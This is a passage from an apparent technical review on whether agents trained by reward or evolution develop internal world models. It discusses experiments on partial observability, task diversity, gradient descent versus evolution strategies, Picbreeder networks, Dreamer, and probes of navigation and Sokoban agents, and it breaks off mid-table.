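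The most useful amount of missing information varied with the task. In a car-racing game, agents could still drive when they saw 30% of the frames, and the networks' internal features were most useful at about 40%. In a grid with apples to collect and fires to avoid, the most accurate models appeared at about 50%. A typical model reliably predicted only the results of moving down or right, which was enough for the agent to get around. In the pole and racing tasks, the best models appeared roughly where the agents' performance began to fall. With still fewer observations, the agent loses track of the environment's state, and the reward provides little signal for improving the model.

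These results show that reward alone can produce an approximate model of the dynamics. They don't show that reward would lead an agent to develop a component for that model, because the researchers supplied a network whose output had to take the form of an observation. The researchers also kept the policies small, since a larger policy might have learned to read the supplied network's output as an arbitrary code. Agents in Yamin and colleagues' ForkWorld weren't given such a network, but those with general-purpose memory still learned to remember the hidden condition they needed.

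### When a random model is good enough

Freeman and colleagues also explain why some tasks create almost no pressure for accuracy. For a pole that is nearly upright, and with suitable units, the equation of motion is

$$\ddot\theta = \theta + u,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from vertical, $\ddot\theta$ is its acceleration and $u$ is the control. Gravity makes a leaning pole lean further. Suppose the controller pushes back in proportion to the angle and the speed, with $u = -k_1\theta - k_2\dot\theta$. The pole returns to vertical whenever $k_1 > 1$ and $k_2 > 0$.

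If the agent's model makes gravity three times too strong, a controller that balances the pole in the model needs $k_1 > 3$ and $k_2 > 0$, so it will also balance the real pole. If the model makes gravity half its real strength, the controller needs only $k_1 > 0.5$. Some controllers designed for that model will fail on the real pole, such as one with $k_1 = 0.7$, but one with $k_1 = 2$ will work. Freeman and colleagues choose all the coefficients of the pole's motion at random. They report that a random search can efficiently find a controller that balances both the invented pole and the real one.

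This works because so many controllers succeed. Selection on this task alone can't favour the true value of gravity over three times that value. The swing-up task tolerates less error, since the agent has to put energy into the pole and then remove it, and no controller of this simple form can do both. As with value equivalence, a model has to be accurate only where its errors would change the outcome.

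### Variety of goals

The 2019 experiments varied how often the agent could see, while more recent ones vary how many goals it has. Letcher and colleagues trained agents in versions of FourRooms, a small maze of four connected rooms, and extracted a transition function from the agents' value estimates. When each move always had the same result, one goal was enough to recover the function almost perfectly. A version with random gusts of wind took four goals, and one with random teleportation took twenty.

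Suppose the hungry forager values chambers A, B and C at 10, 4 and 0, and the tunnel at 4. If the tunnel always leads to the same chamber, that chamber must be B, but if chance is involved, the tunnel might instead lead to A 40% of the time and C otherwise. Recovering uncertain dynamics therefore takes more goals, although Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate dynamics from only four goals in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a continuous range of positions.

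Agents that performed better also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This doesn't show that the model caused the better performance, because accurate value estimates improve both the agent's choices and the model researchers extract from them.

Other studies examine the internal representations of networks trained on correct answers rather than reward. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, generated families of related tasks on integers and permutations to vary the number of tasks precisely. Their initial results suggest that more tasks lead to richer representations. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained transformers on different combinations of seven tasks, including calculating distances and triangle areas. Networks trained on a single task represented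 the same world in varied ways, while training on two tasks produced more regular representations. Both findings fit the prediction that task variety favours a shared model, but a network given the right answer to every question gets far more guidance than an agent given only a reward.

The mix of tasks matters as well as the number. According to a theorem in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), if training draws evenly from all the tasks in a broad class, a bias towards simple functions does not favour a faithful representation over a scrambled one, because both are equally complex to use when averaged over the tasks. If training favours simple tasks even slightly, the network recovers the underlying variables up to a simple transformation. For the forager, simple tasks are those whose payoffs vary smoothly with dampness.

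*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on agents trained by reward. The researchers built a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent combines objects to make a target object. The rules for combining objects never change, but the agent sees only the target and has to learn the recipe. The researchers separately varied the layout of the walls, the objects in a recipe and the structure of the recipe.

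With more variety of any of these kinds, agents' success dropped less when they moved to new tasks, and their first predictions of reward on those tasks were more accurate. In a second environment, where agents push objects around a plane, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points to about 50 as the number of object assignments rose from 1 to 1,000. Knowing how objects combine would help an agent transfer in this way, but so would general habits of searching and carrying, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

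When the tasks changed nine times in a row, a small amount of variety helped agents learn each new set, but large amounts made them level off at a lower success rate on new tasks, even as they kept improving on old ones. This pattern appeared with different learning algorithms, memory designs and network sizes. An environment that favors general knowledge can therefore also make an agent less able to update that knowledge.

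### Long tasks, change and stored answers

Long tasks raise the value of a model when early choices depend on what will happen much later. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, deeper goals require more accurate transition probabilities. But some long tasks don't require a model, since a forager can reach a distant river by always walking downhill. Long tasks also delay the reward from which the agent would learn a model. Seth and colleagues found deep recipes hard to learn from scratch, so they included recipes of all six depths in every set of tasks. Learning the shallow recipes helped agents learn the deep ones, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length.

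Change has two opposite effects. Return to the wet and dry years, and suppose they are equally common overall but the weather tends to persist. Foragers that inherit their parents' type carry a record of last year's weather, because only the matching type survived it. Rivoire and Leibler's formulas give the value of this record and the extra value of a perfect cue:

| Chance that the weather changes from one year to the next | Value of last year's weather, in bits | Extra value of a perfect cue, in bits |
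|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

When the weather rarely changes, a sensor that reduces offspring by more than about 5% is not worth having, because inheritance already provides most of the information. When each year's weather is independent of the last, memory is useless and only fresh observation helps. The same calculation applies to changes within a lifetime, with the forager's own memory in place of inheritance. A fixed response can be enough if conditions never change during the forager's life, and there is nothing to model if they change without any pattern.

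Fast change can still be predictable. If wet and dry years strictly alternate, last year's weather provides a full bit of information about this year's, but a forager benefits only if it does the opposite of what worked last time. To do that, it needs to encode a rule for how the environment changes as well as a record of its state. The Banyan experiment is only indirect evidence on this point, because its agents adapted by continuing to train rather than by updating an internal state during a task.

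Limited memory favours a model when there are too many answers to store. In a burrow with five tunnels, each open or blocked, a table of routes to one chamber has only 32 entries and gives an answer immediately. A forager with a map stores five connections but may need ten checks to plan each trip, so the table could easily be the better choice. The map has the advantage in a burrow with 20 tunnels, where the table would need more than a million entries. Which is better also depends on how often the forager travels, since it has to repeat the planning for every trip.

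### The conditions compared

Proofs and calculations cover most of the conditions, but few experiments have varied one condition at a time in agents trained only on reward and then looked for an internal model.

| Condition | Predicted effect on the value of a model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing observations | Higher when past observations can fill the gaps, lower again when glimpses become too rare | Strong theory for memory; moderate experimental support for models of dynamics, since Freeman and colleagues built in a place for one |
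| Variety of goals | Higher when goals depend on different facts and the agent uses shared structure for them | Strong theory; moderate experimental support, much of it from networks not trained on reward |
| Long horizons | Higher when early choices depend on the details of later events, though the model becomes harder to learn | Strong proof for demanding goals; weak experimental support |
| Change within a lifetime | Highest when change is too fast for a fixed response but regular enough to predict | Clear calculations; weak and indirect experimental support |
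| Limited memory for stored answers | Higher once computing an answer costs less than storing it | Strong arithmetic in simple cases; little direct experimental support |
| Cost of sensing and computation | Lower, and selection removes the model if it costs more than it returns | Strong theory for evolving lineages, with support from animals that lose costly senses; weak for gradient descent, which usually charges nothing for computation |

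## Whether gradient descent and mutation can reach a model step by step

A model of the environment may never arise, even if having one would help an agent far more than it would hurt. Selection theorems describe successful agents but don't establish whether training will produce them. If low regret requires memory, a training run can either develop memory or end with high regret, and both outcomes are consistent with the theorem. In ForkWorld, even the recurrent agent that was told the hidden condition often failed. Training works through small changes, so a model is likely to arise only if each change along the way improves performance or at least doesn't reduce it.

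### Memory that pays only when the agent uses it

Suppose the forager has one weight, $m$, that sets how much it remembers about the last sighting, and another, $u$, that sets how much this memory influences its search. Neither helps without the other. Count reward as the gain over guessing, let it equal $m \cdot u$, and let neither weight grow beyond 1. The slopes that gradient descent follows are then

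$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial m} = u, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial u} = m.$$

If both weights are zero, both slopes are zero and the forager never improves, even though it would earn 1 with a full memory that it fully used. If both weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, the first step takes each to 0.011. Both then grow by 10% a step and reach 1 after about 48 steps. From a start of 0.0001, they take about 97 steps. If the weights start with opposite signs, the one closer to zero usually changes sign, after which both grow. Two negative weights work as well as two positive ones because the two reversals of the signal cancel. Networks start with random weights, so gradient descent rarely gets stuck at exactly zero.

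A small penalty on memory can change the outcome. Suppose memory reduces reward by $0.05|m|$. The slope for $m$ is now $u - 0.05$, which is negative when $u$ is 0.01. The memory shrinks to zero within three steps, before the forager has learned to use it, even though a full memory would earn 0.95 after the penalty.

| Starting value of both weights | Cost of memory | Result of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
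| 0 | none | never moves |
| 0.01 | none | both reach 1 in about 48 steps |
| 0.01 | $0.05m^2$ | both reach 1 in about 51 steps |
| 0.01 | $0.05\lvert m\rvert$ | memory disappears in 3 steps |
| 0.03 | $0.05\lvert m\rvert$ | both reach 1 in about 56 steps |

The squared penalty does little to hinder the first steps toward a memory, because it is almost zero when the memory is tiny. Weight decay, the most common penalty in deep learning, has this shape. A penalty proportional to the amount of memory is largest relative to the benefit when the memory is too small to be useful. Brain tissue that uses energy whether or not it helps the animal might impose a proportional penalty.

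The same obstacle arises for mutation in a different form. Suppose the forager's genome has one switch for remembering and another for using what it remembers, and each flips in one offspring out of 1,000. In a population of 1,000, both switches flip in the same offspring about once in 1,000 generations. But if one switch alone is harmless, its carriers can persist by chance, which biologists call *drift*. Each generation adds about one new carrier of each switch, and the number of existing carriers stays the same on average, so after $t$ generations there are about $t$ carriers of each. The other switch flips in one in 1,000 of their offspring, so the expected number of foragers with both reaches one after about 32 generations. If unused memory lowers fitness and only the fittest reproduce, the carriers die out, and both switches must again flip in the same offspring.

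The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues adds random noise to every weight, so it always changes $m$ and $u$ together. Starting from $m = u = 0$, half of these changes make the product $mu$ positive. But with the penalty of $0.05|m|$, a change helps only if $u$ has the same sign as $m$ and a magnitude above 0.05. About one copy in six meets this condition if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, but only about one in 3.5 million does if the standard deviation is 0.01.

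### Finding out which change helped

A real memory also has to last from the sighting to the search. Suppose a fraction $w$ of it survives each time step, and the search comes $T$ steps after the sighting. The reward is then $m \cdot w^T \cdot u$, and the slope for $m$ is $w^T u$. In a recurrent network, SGD computes this slope by *backpropagation through time*, which goes backwards through the sequence, multiplying the signal by $w$ at every step. If 90% of the memory survives each step, a 20-step gap reduces the slope to 12% of what it would be with no gap. The two weights then grow by 1.2% per update instead of 10%, and need about 380 updates instead of 48. With a 50-step gap, they need almost 9,000. If $w$ is 1.1, the signal grows 117-fold over 50 steps and the updates become unstable.

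Designers deal with this partly through architecture. An LSTM has a path along which $w$ can stay close to 1, and a transformer can access the sighting directly. But engineers often cut long sequences into pieces to save computation. If a piece covers 20 steps, the gradient doesn't reflect the benefit of a memory that becomes useful 50 steps later.

Evolution strategies need no backward pass. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives their estimate of the gradient, which in the notation used here is

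$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon$ for random noise, $\sigma$ for the size of the perturbation and $f$ for the return from one episode.

With a finite number of samples, the estimate is noisy. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that part of this noise is proportional to the unperturbed agent's reward and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Testing each perturbation together with its mirror image cancels most of this part.

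The remaining noise grows with the number of weights. If reward is roughly linear over the range of the perturbations, a gradient estimate from $n$ mirrored pairs for a network with $d$ weights has a typical error of $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$ times the length of the true gradient. With 167,000 weights and 5,000 pairs, the error is almost six times as long as the gradient. The steps still lead uphill on average, but most of each step is in directions unrelated to reward.

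A genetic algorithm uses the scores only to rank the networks, so a network that narrowly misses the cutoff fares no better than one that fails completely. Random variation in the scores can also hide small advantages. At the start of the memory example, with both weights at 0.01, the memory adds 0.0001 to the reward. If chance makes an episode's score vary by about 0.5, the algorithm would have to average about 25 million episodes to reduce the noise to the size of that advantage. Selection by rank can therefore improve a memory that already works fairly well using far fewer episodes than it needs to favor one that barely works.

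### When evolution behaves like gradient descent

Despite these differences, the simplest kind of evolutionary search amounts to a noisy form of gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyse a single network whose weights all receive small random changes. In one version, the network keeps a change only if its loss $U$, the quantity that training tries to reduce, does not increase. As the mutations become very small, the weights $x$ move according to

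$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|} + \text{noise},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the mutations. The first term is a step of fixed length down the gradient. If the network also keeps some harmful changes, with a probability that falls as the harm grows, the first term becomes ordinary gradient descent.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this with a network of eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine curve. When they averaged the weights of 100 evolutionary runs from the same starting point, they got almost exactly the network that gradient descent produced.

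A single run wanders much more than the average does. The size of the noise in the formula implies that the directed movement catches up with the wandering only after about $\pi$ times as many mutations as there are weights, or about 23,500 mutations for this network. Wandering does little harm in directions that don't affect the loss, and it can help on a plateau, where every small change is neutral. Gradient descent stops there, but the mutating network drifts and may reach a slope.

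The result assumes that the same weights always produce the same loss, whereas a forager's score also depends on luck. It doesn't cover large mutations, populations whose members interact, or mutations that add new connections. Where it applies, small mutations lead on average to the same networks as gradient descent, so they won't produce a world model if gradient descent doesn't.

With larger perturbations, an evolution strategy arrives at different networks than gradient descent does. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that an evolution strategy maximises the average reward of a cloud of perturbed networks, while gradient descent maximises the reward of one network. They compared the two on simple two-parameter landscapes. In one, a strip with no reward and no gradient separated the starting point from an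 area of higher reward. Gradient descent stopped at the edge of the strip, but an evolution strategy with large perturbations crossed it because part of its cloud already reached the far side. In another, the path to the highest reward steadily narrowed. Gradient descent followed it to the end, while the evolution strategy stopped early because too much of its cloud fell outside the path.

The same averaging can let the forager's memory grow despite the penalty on it. With both weights at 0.01 and a penalty of $0.05|m|$, gradient descent removed the memory. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the perturbations put $m$ on both sides of zero almost equally often, and the slopes of the penalty on the two sides nearly cancel. The average slope falls from 0.05 to about 0.004, which is less than the benefit of 0.01, so the memory grows. The narrowing path suggests that large perturbations can also do harm. A memory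 that updates its probabilities precisely may need finely adjusted weights, and large perturbations would then push the search towards a cruder one that is less sensitive to changes in its weights.

Lehman and colleagues also found this tendency toward robustness in a realistic task, in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. They compared networks trained by an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method, all of which scored about 6,000 points. After random changes to the weights, the networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm had worked only with mutations about a ninth as large as the evolution strategy's perturbations, because larger ones too often ruined the offspring. Mutations that small also make it harder to jump past a drop in performance like the forager's. The experiment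 tested only robustness to changed weights, and Lehman and colleagues leave open whether the networks are also robust to changed environments.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu and colleagues successfully evolved all the weights of a language model, although the formula for noise suggests that evolution strategies should fail on very large networks. With a billion weights and a population of 30, the error would be about 5,800 times as long as the gradient. *ESSAM* (2026) reports that researchers long thought such searches too hard, and usually evolved only a small part of a language model, such as its last layer or a compact set of added weights. The most likely explanation for the success is that most directions hardly affect the reward of an already well-trained network, so errors in those directions do no damage.

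Later work builds on this. *ESSAM* combines an evolution strategy with a technique that looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little harm, and applies the combination to mathematical reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to improve a model's awareness of its own knowledge. The score depends on how well the model's answer to a question fits its separate report on whether it knows the answer. Ordinary gradient training does not handle such a score easily because it works on one example at a time, but an evolution strategy needs only the final score.

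These experiments all start with models that gradient descent has already trained on huge amounts of text. The networks can already store information and use it later, so the search starts far from the flat region around zero. The results show that evolution can adjust existing structure in very large networks, but not that it could build that structure from random weights.

### The preference for simple functions

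Many different networks can earn the same reward, and a training method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to produce some of them rather than others. One reason to expect a bias towards simple functions is that they leave more of the weights free to vary. For example, a network with 32 on/off settings might have to find routes through a burrow with five tunnels. A table of the right answers for all 32 tunnel configurations uses every setting, so only one arrangement produces it. A map with a rule for reading it might need 10 settings and leave 22 free, so about four million arrangements produce it. If training were equally likely to produce any working arrangement, it would almost always produce the map.

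The same arithmetic can favour a shortcut. If always keeping the wall on the left needs only three settings, 128 times as many arrangements produce that rule as produce the map. If the rule also solves every burrow in training, a bias towards simplicity would favour it over the map.

Experiments have found a similar tendency in SGD, although it does not choose at random. According to *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), almost all of a network's early improvement matches what a linear classifier could achieve, and the network learns more complex distinctions later. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks can rely entirely on the simplest useful feature and ignore more complicated ones that predict the answer just as well.

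The memory example shows how the order of learning can prevent an agent from learning a model. Suppose moss is on the right log in 95% of training hunts. The forager soon learns to follow the moss, which requires no memory, so remembering the last sighting can then help only in the remaining 5%. If this cuts the slopes to a twentieth of their former size, the two memory weights grow by 0.5% a step and need about 920 steps instead of 48. If the moss is always on the right log, the weights never grow, and the problem would show only after training, in a forest without moss.

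The noise in SGD adds a bias of its own. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) builds on the result that SGD behaves as if it penalized the average squared size of the gradient. Suppose the forager's task requires $m \cdot u = 1$, and its weights can be any size. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) produce identical behavior, but chance errors produce gradients whose squared size is proportional to $m^2 + u^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. SGD therefore drifts towards the balanced pair. The paper proves that, under this penalty, deep linear networks of different designs learn the same internal representation, apart from rotation and scaling. This would make trained networks more alike, but linear networks are very simple, and the shared representation need not be a model of the environment's dynamics.

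Evolution also finds shortcuts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from dozens of researchers, and one of its four categories covers cases where the fitness function rewarded something other than what its designer wanted. These anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they show that mutation and selection don't prevent it.

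### One image from two kinds of network

Networks that draw pictures provide striking evidence that the path of training affects internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, with no set target, and the site mutated the networks behind them to produce the next generation. The mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections.

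One of these lineages led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into an equivalent layered one, replaced the weights with random values and trained it by SGD to draw the same skull. The trained network gave practically the same output as the evolved one for every possible input. But left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network and persisted, while in the trained network it appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

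Changing single weights revealed the same contrast. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth and changing another made an eye wink, while in the trained network such changes distorted the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it encodes one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They describe the evolved network as close to a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

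A reward that depends only on the finished image can't distinguish these networks, but Picbreeder users also selected among each network's mutated offspring. A network that stored symmetry in one place tended to have symmetric offspring, which gave users more to choose from. Kumar and colleagues also stress the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features built on existing symmetry, whereas SGD optimized for the finished picture from the start.

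This does not establish that evolution builds better models than SGD, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim it does. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human selectors. It produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the original networks, a sign of fracture, so the fixed target may matter more than the search method.

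The comparison also changes several things at once, because the evolved network grew its own sparse wiring while SGD received a layered network with many more possible connections. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved wiring, randomised the other weights and trained them with Adam, a common variant of SGD. The resulting network had partly regular features, many of them symmetric. They also pruned a dense trained network by repeatedly removing neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining it as they went. This reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer features. Three standard pruning methods left just as few weights but didn't have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered as well as their number. Part of the difference that Kumar and colleagues found is therefore due to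 wiring, although retraining never fully recovered the structure of the original.

Human taste may explain another part of the difference. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors. Changing the weights of one skull network from this system usually produced other skull-like images, so it was more orderly than the SGD network, but no single weight controlled a recognisable feature such as the mouth. The paper warns that this skull differs from the original, and that the comparison with SGD does not separate the effect of the search method from that of the freedom to grow new connections. The famous examples are also successes from an archive of thousands of images, so they are better evidence of what evolved networks can be like than of what they are usually like.

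Gradient descent can find more regular structure if the objective asks for it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the activations of the first and reconstruct them. The first network then had to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. In one version, the autoencoder had to summarise a neuron's activity over all 65,536 pixels of an image in just two numbers. Irregular patterns don't survive such compression, and a network trained this way to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular features.

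The added objective also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, a task with definite right answers in which numbers wrap around after 96. With ordinary training, the transformer fitted its examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve unseen problems. With the extra objective, the typical run generalised about 12 times sooner. SGD could evidently reach the general solution in both cases, but it took far longer when it was minimising almost nothing except the loss on the training examples.

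The difference in structure also affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared hand-built and trained networks that compute $|x|$. Using only positive values of $x$, they repeatedly retrained each network on a steeper or shallower slope and then back on the original. The hand-built network, in which a single weight sets the slope on both sides, stayed far more accurate for negative values. This advantage disappeared if the new slope was too far from the old one, because the updates then broke the symmetry. Selection on a single fixed task never favors this adaptability, but selection on a long series of related tasks might.

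### Why designers add prediction objectives

The forager's memory failed to grow because it was useful only with another part that did not exist yet. A prediction objective removes this dependence. Suppose the network must also report where the beetle is, with a penalty of $\tfrac12(1-m)^2$ for remembering too little. At $m = u = 0$, the slope for $m$ is now 1 instead of 0. Memory grows first, and as soon as some exists, using it increases reward. Both weights reach 1 within 17 steps from exactly zero. A penalty of $0.05|m|$ no longer prevents this.

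Prediction also supplies much more information than a reward at the end of a hunt, since every observation can give the network thousands of numbers to predict. But most of those numbers may be irrelevant. If a beetle covers 4 of an image's 4,096 pixels, a model that leaves it out still gets about 99.9% of the pixels right. The reward signal gives the beetle more weight but provides little information, so it isn't obvious which signal should shape the model more.

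*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. The agent's model of its environment is a recurrent network that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts the next state from the agent's action. It is trained to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward from these states. The policy learns entirely from sequences that the model generates.

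In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, the researchers stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the internal state. On average over 14 tasks, removing the reconstruction signal hurt performance far more than removing the reward and value signals. The network had the same capacity in each case, so the difference came from what training could find. But the ablation tested a system designed around reconstruction, and MuZero performs very well without reconstruction. The result therefore shows that reward was a poor training signal for this model, but it doesn't rule out that reward could produce a model in another system.

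*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) separates the two stages further. Its agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to predict recorded video of the game Minecraft, and only then began to learn from reward, by practising inside the resulting model. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in sequence, without playing the real game during training.

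## What has been found inside agents trained by gradient descent

Dreamer contains a world model because its designers trained part of it to predict. To find out whether reward alone can produce one, researchers have to look inside agents that never had a prediction objective. Most who do so look for information about the current state, such as the layout of a building, and far fewer look for information about what actions lead to. Li and colleagues observe that the representations reported in such agents are usually closer to models of the state.

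### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses. Each agent received the coordinates of a goal, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. It sensed only changes in its own position and heading, and had no vision, hearing or touch. The policy was an LSTM, whose memory is a list of numbers with no spatial layout. The reward depended on progress towards the goal and on reaching it.

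In houses they had never visited, the agents reached 95.1% of their goals. They scored 62.9% for efficiency, a measure that compares each successful route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A standard wall-following algorithm scored 46% for efficiency, even when it was given the direction to turn at every wall.

The agents depended heavily on memory. When the researchers erased everything but the latest observation, success fell to almost zero. Performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. This test puts agents that trained with unlimited memory at somewhat of a disadvantage, but agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps also did worse. The memory also contained information that no sensor provided, since a linear probe could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, against 50% for guessing.

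To test for a map, the researchers let one agent reach its goal and copied its final memory into a second agent, which then made the same trip. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, but in different houses. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, 22 points more than the first, mostly because it left out detours. Control agents, given either an empty memory or one that an untrained network had formed along the same route, scored about 13 points lower than the second agent, so the copied memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points. The copied memory was just as useful for the return trip, which suggests that it held more than a list of moves.

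The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the area near the agent's route from the agent's memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area that was free in both the drawing and the true plan by the area that was free in either. The score averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. If the two plans have equal free areas, about 49% of each plan's free area overlaps with the other's for trained agents, and 22% for untrained ones. Some of the overlap may come from the decoder itself, since it can learn that a wall often has another one parallel to it. But it could do the same with an untrained agent's memory, so the difference must come from learning to navigate.

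These maps were selective, with a poorer record of loops that the agent had walked than of the rest of its route. An agent trained in a single house, with the same coordinates every time, memorised the shortest routes, so it always succeeded in that house but never in a new one. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memory of agents with a depth camera, and they suggest that sight makes easier strategies available. Failing to decode a map doesn't prove that there is none, but the result fits the finding of Freeman and colleagues that agents developed usable models only when observations were missing.

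A floor plan mainly describes the state. It also determines which steps a wall will block, but these tests don't show whether the agents predict the result of a step before taking it.

### Beliefs about hidden variables

When researchers design an environment themselves, they can calculate the exact belief state and compare it with an agent's memory. *Recurrent Networks, Hidden States and Beliefs in Partially Observable Environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) makes this comparison for recurrent networks that learned the value of each action. The mutual information between the memory and the belief state rose during training, and architectures that reached higher mutual information also earned more reward. Some environments included hidden variables that were irrelevant to the best action, and the memory came to carry less information about these.

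That last result is an important control, because even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of its inputs, but those traces would not favour the relevant variables. However, mutual information measures every statistical dependence, including any that the network cannot use.

Work from 2026 on ForkWorld and on robot imitation supports the same pattern in small tasks. The finding is limited because the memory often needs to hold only one or two bits rather than a full belief state.

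Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents*, studied recurrent networks trained on many tasks from one family, which must use memory to learn each new task. In one kind of task, the agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown chances of paying out. An ideal Bayesian player needs to remember only how often each lever has paid and failed to pay. The trained networks behaved much like this ideal player. The researchers also looked for a mapping between the internal states of the two systems that stays correct as new observations arrive, and found that one system could approximately simulate the other.

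This is stronger evidence than similar behaviour, because two agents can make the same choices for different reasons. But some of the study's tasks trained the networks directly to predict, so only the lever tasks show what training on reward can produce. In the lever tasks, the agent estimates what each action yields, which is a simple model of consequences, but it never has to work out how an action changes the situation it faces next.

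### Dynamics in value estimates

Agents' Q-values, which estimate future reward, provide some evidence about longer consequences. Letcher and colleagues took agents that had learned to move the Reacher arm to given positions, and extracted a transition function from their Q-values. They then trained new policies entirely inside this model. The policies were close to optimal at reaching target velocities, although the original agents had trained only on positions. The Q-values therefore contained information about the dynamics that was useful beyond the training goals. Because a separate procedure extracted the model, the experiment does not show that the original agents used this information.

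Naderi and colleagues also conclude that their Crafter agent's value function forms a world model after many training steps, but their edits to game states do not show how the network computes its outputs.

### A network that behaves as if it plans

The most detailed evidence about whether agents model the consequences of their actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The puzzles in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playable area. A program generates hundreds of thousands of them, and researchers test the agents on puzzles they didn't see in training.

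Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, whose memory has the same layout as the board. The main version has three layers, each storing a set of numbers for every square. The layers use *convolutions*, which apply the same small set of weights around each square, so a square's numbers depend mostly on those of its neighbours. The network runs through its layers three times, called ticks, before each move. It learns from reward by a policy gradient and also learns to estimate future reward, but it is not trained to predict the board.

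Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They expected an agent that plans to cope with new puzzles, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time to think. The DRC solved 99% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty. When the puzzles had seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle, while the network kept running, raised its success rate on harder puzzles by about 5%. We would expect these results from an agent that plans, but a large collection of learned rules might produce the same behaviour.

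### The plans inside the Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves. They trained a DRC for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of new puzzles. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does. Such an agent needs some way to predict consequences, but not necessarily a separate world model.

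The researchers guessed that the network might store its plan square by square. For each square, they used one linear probe to try to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to try to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For both, the possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode.

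The smallest probes had 160 weights and received only the numbers that one layer stored for the square in question. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They scored each probe by its macro F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. That matters here because "never" is the right answer for most squares. These are the average scores for the second layer:

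| What the probe receives | Agent's next approach | Next push of a box |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
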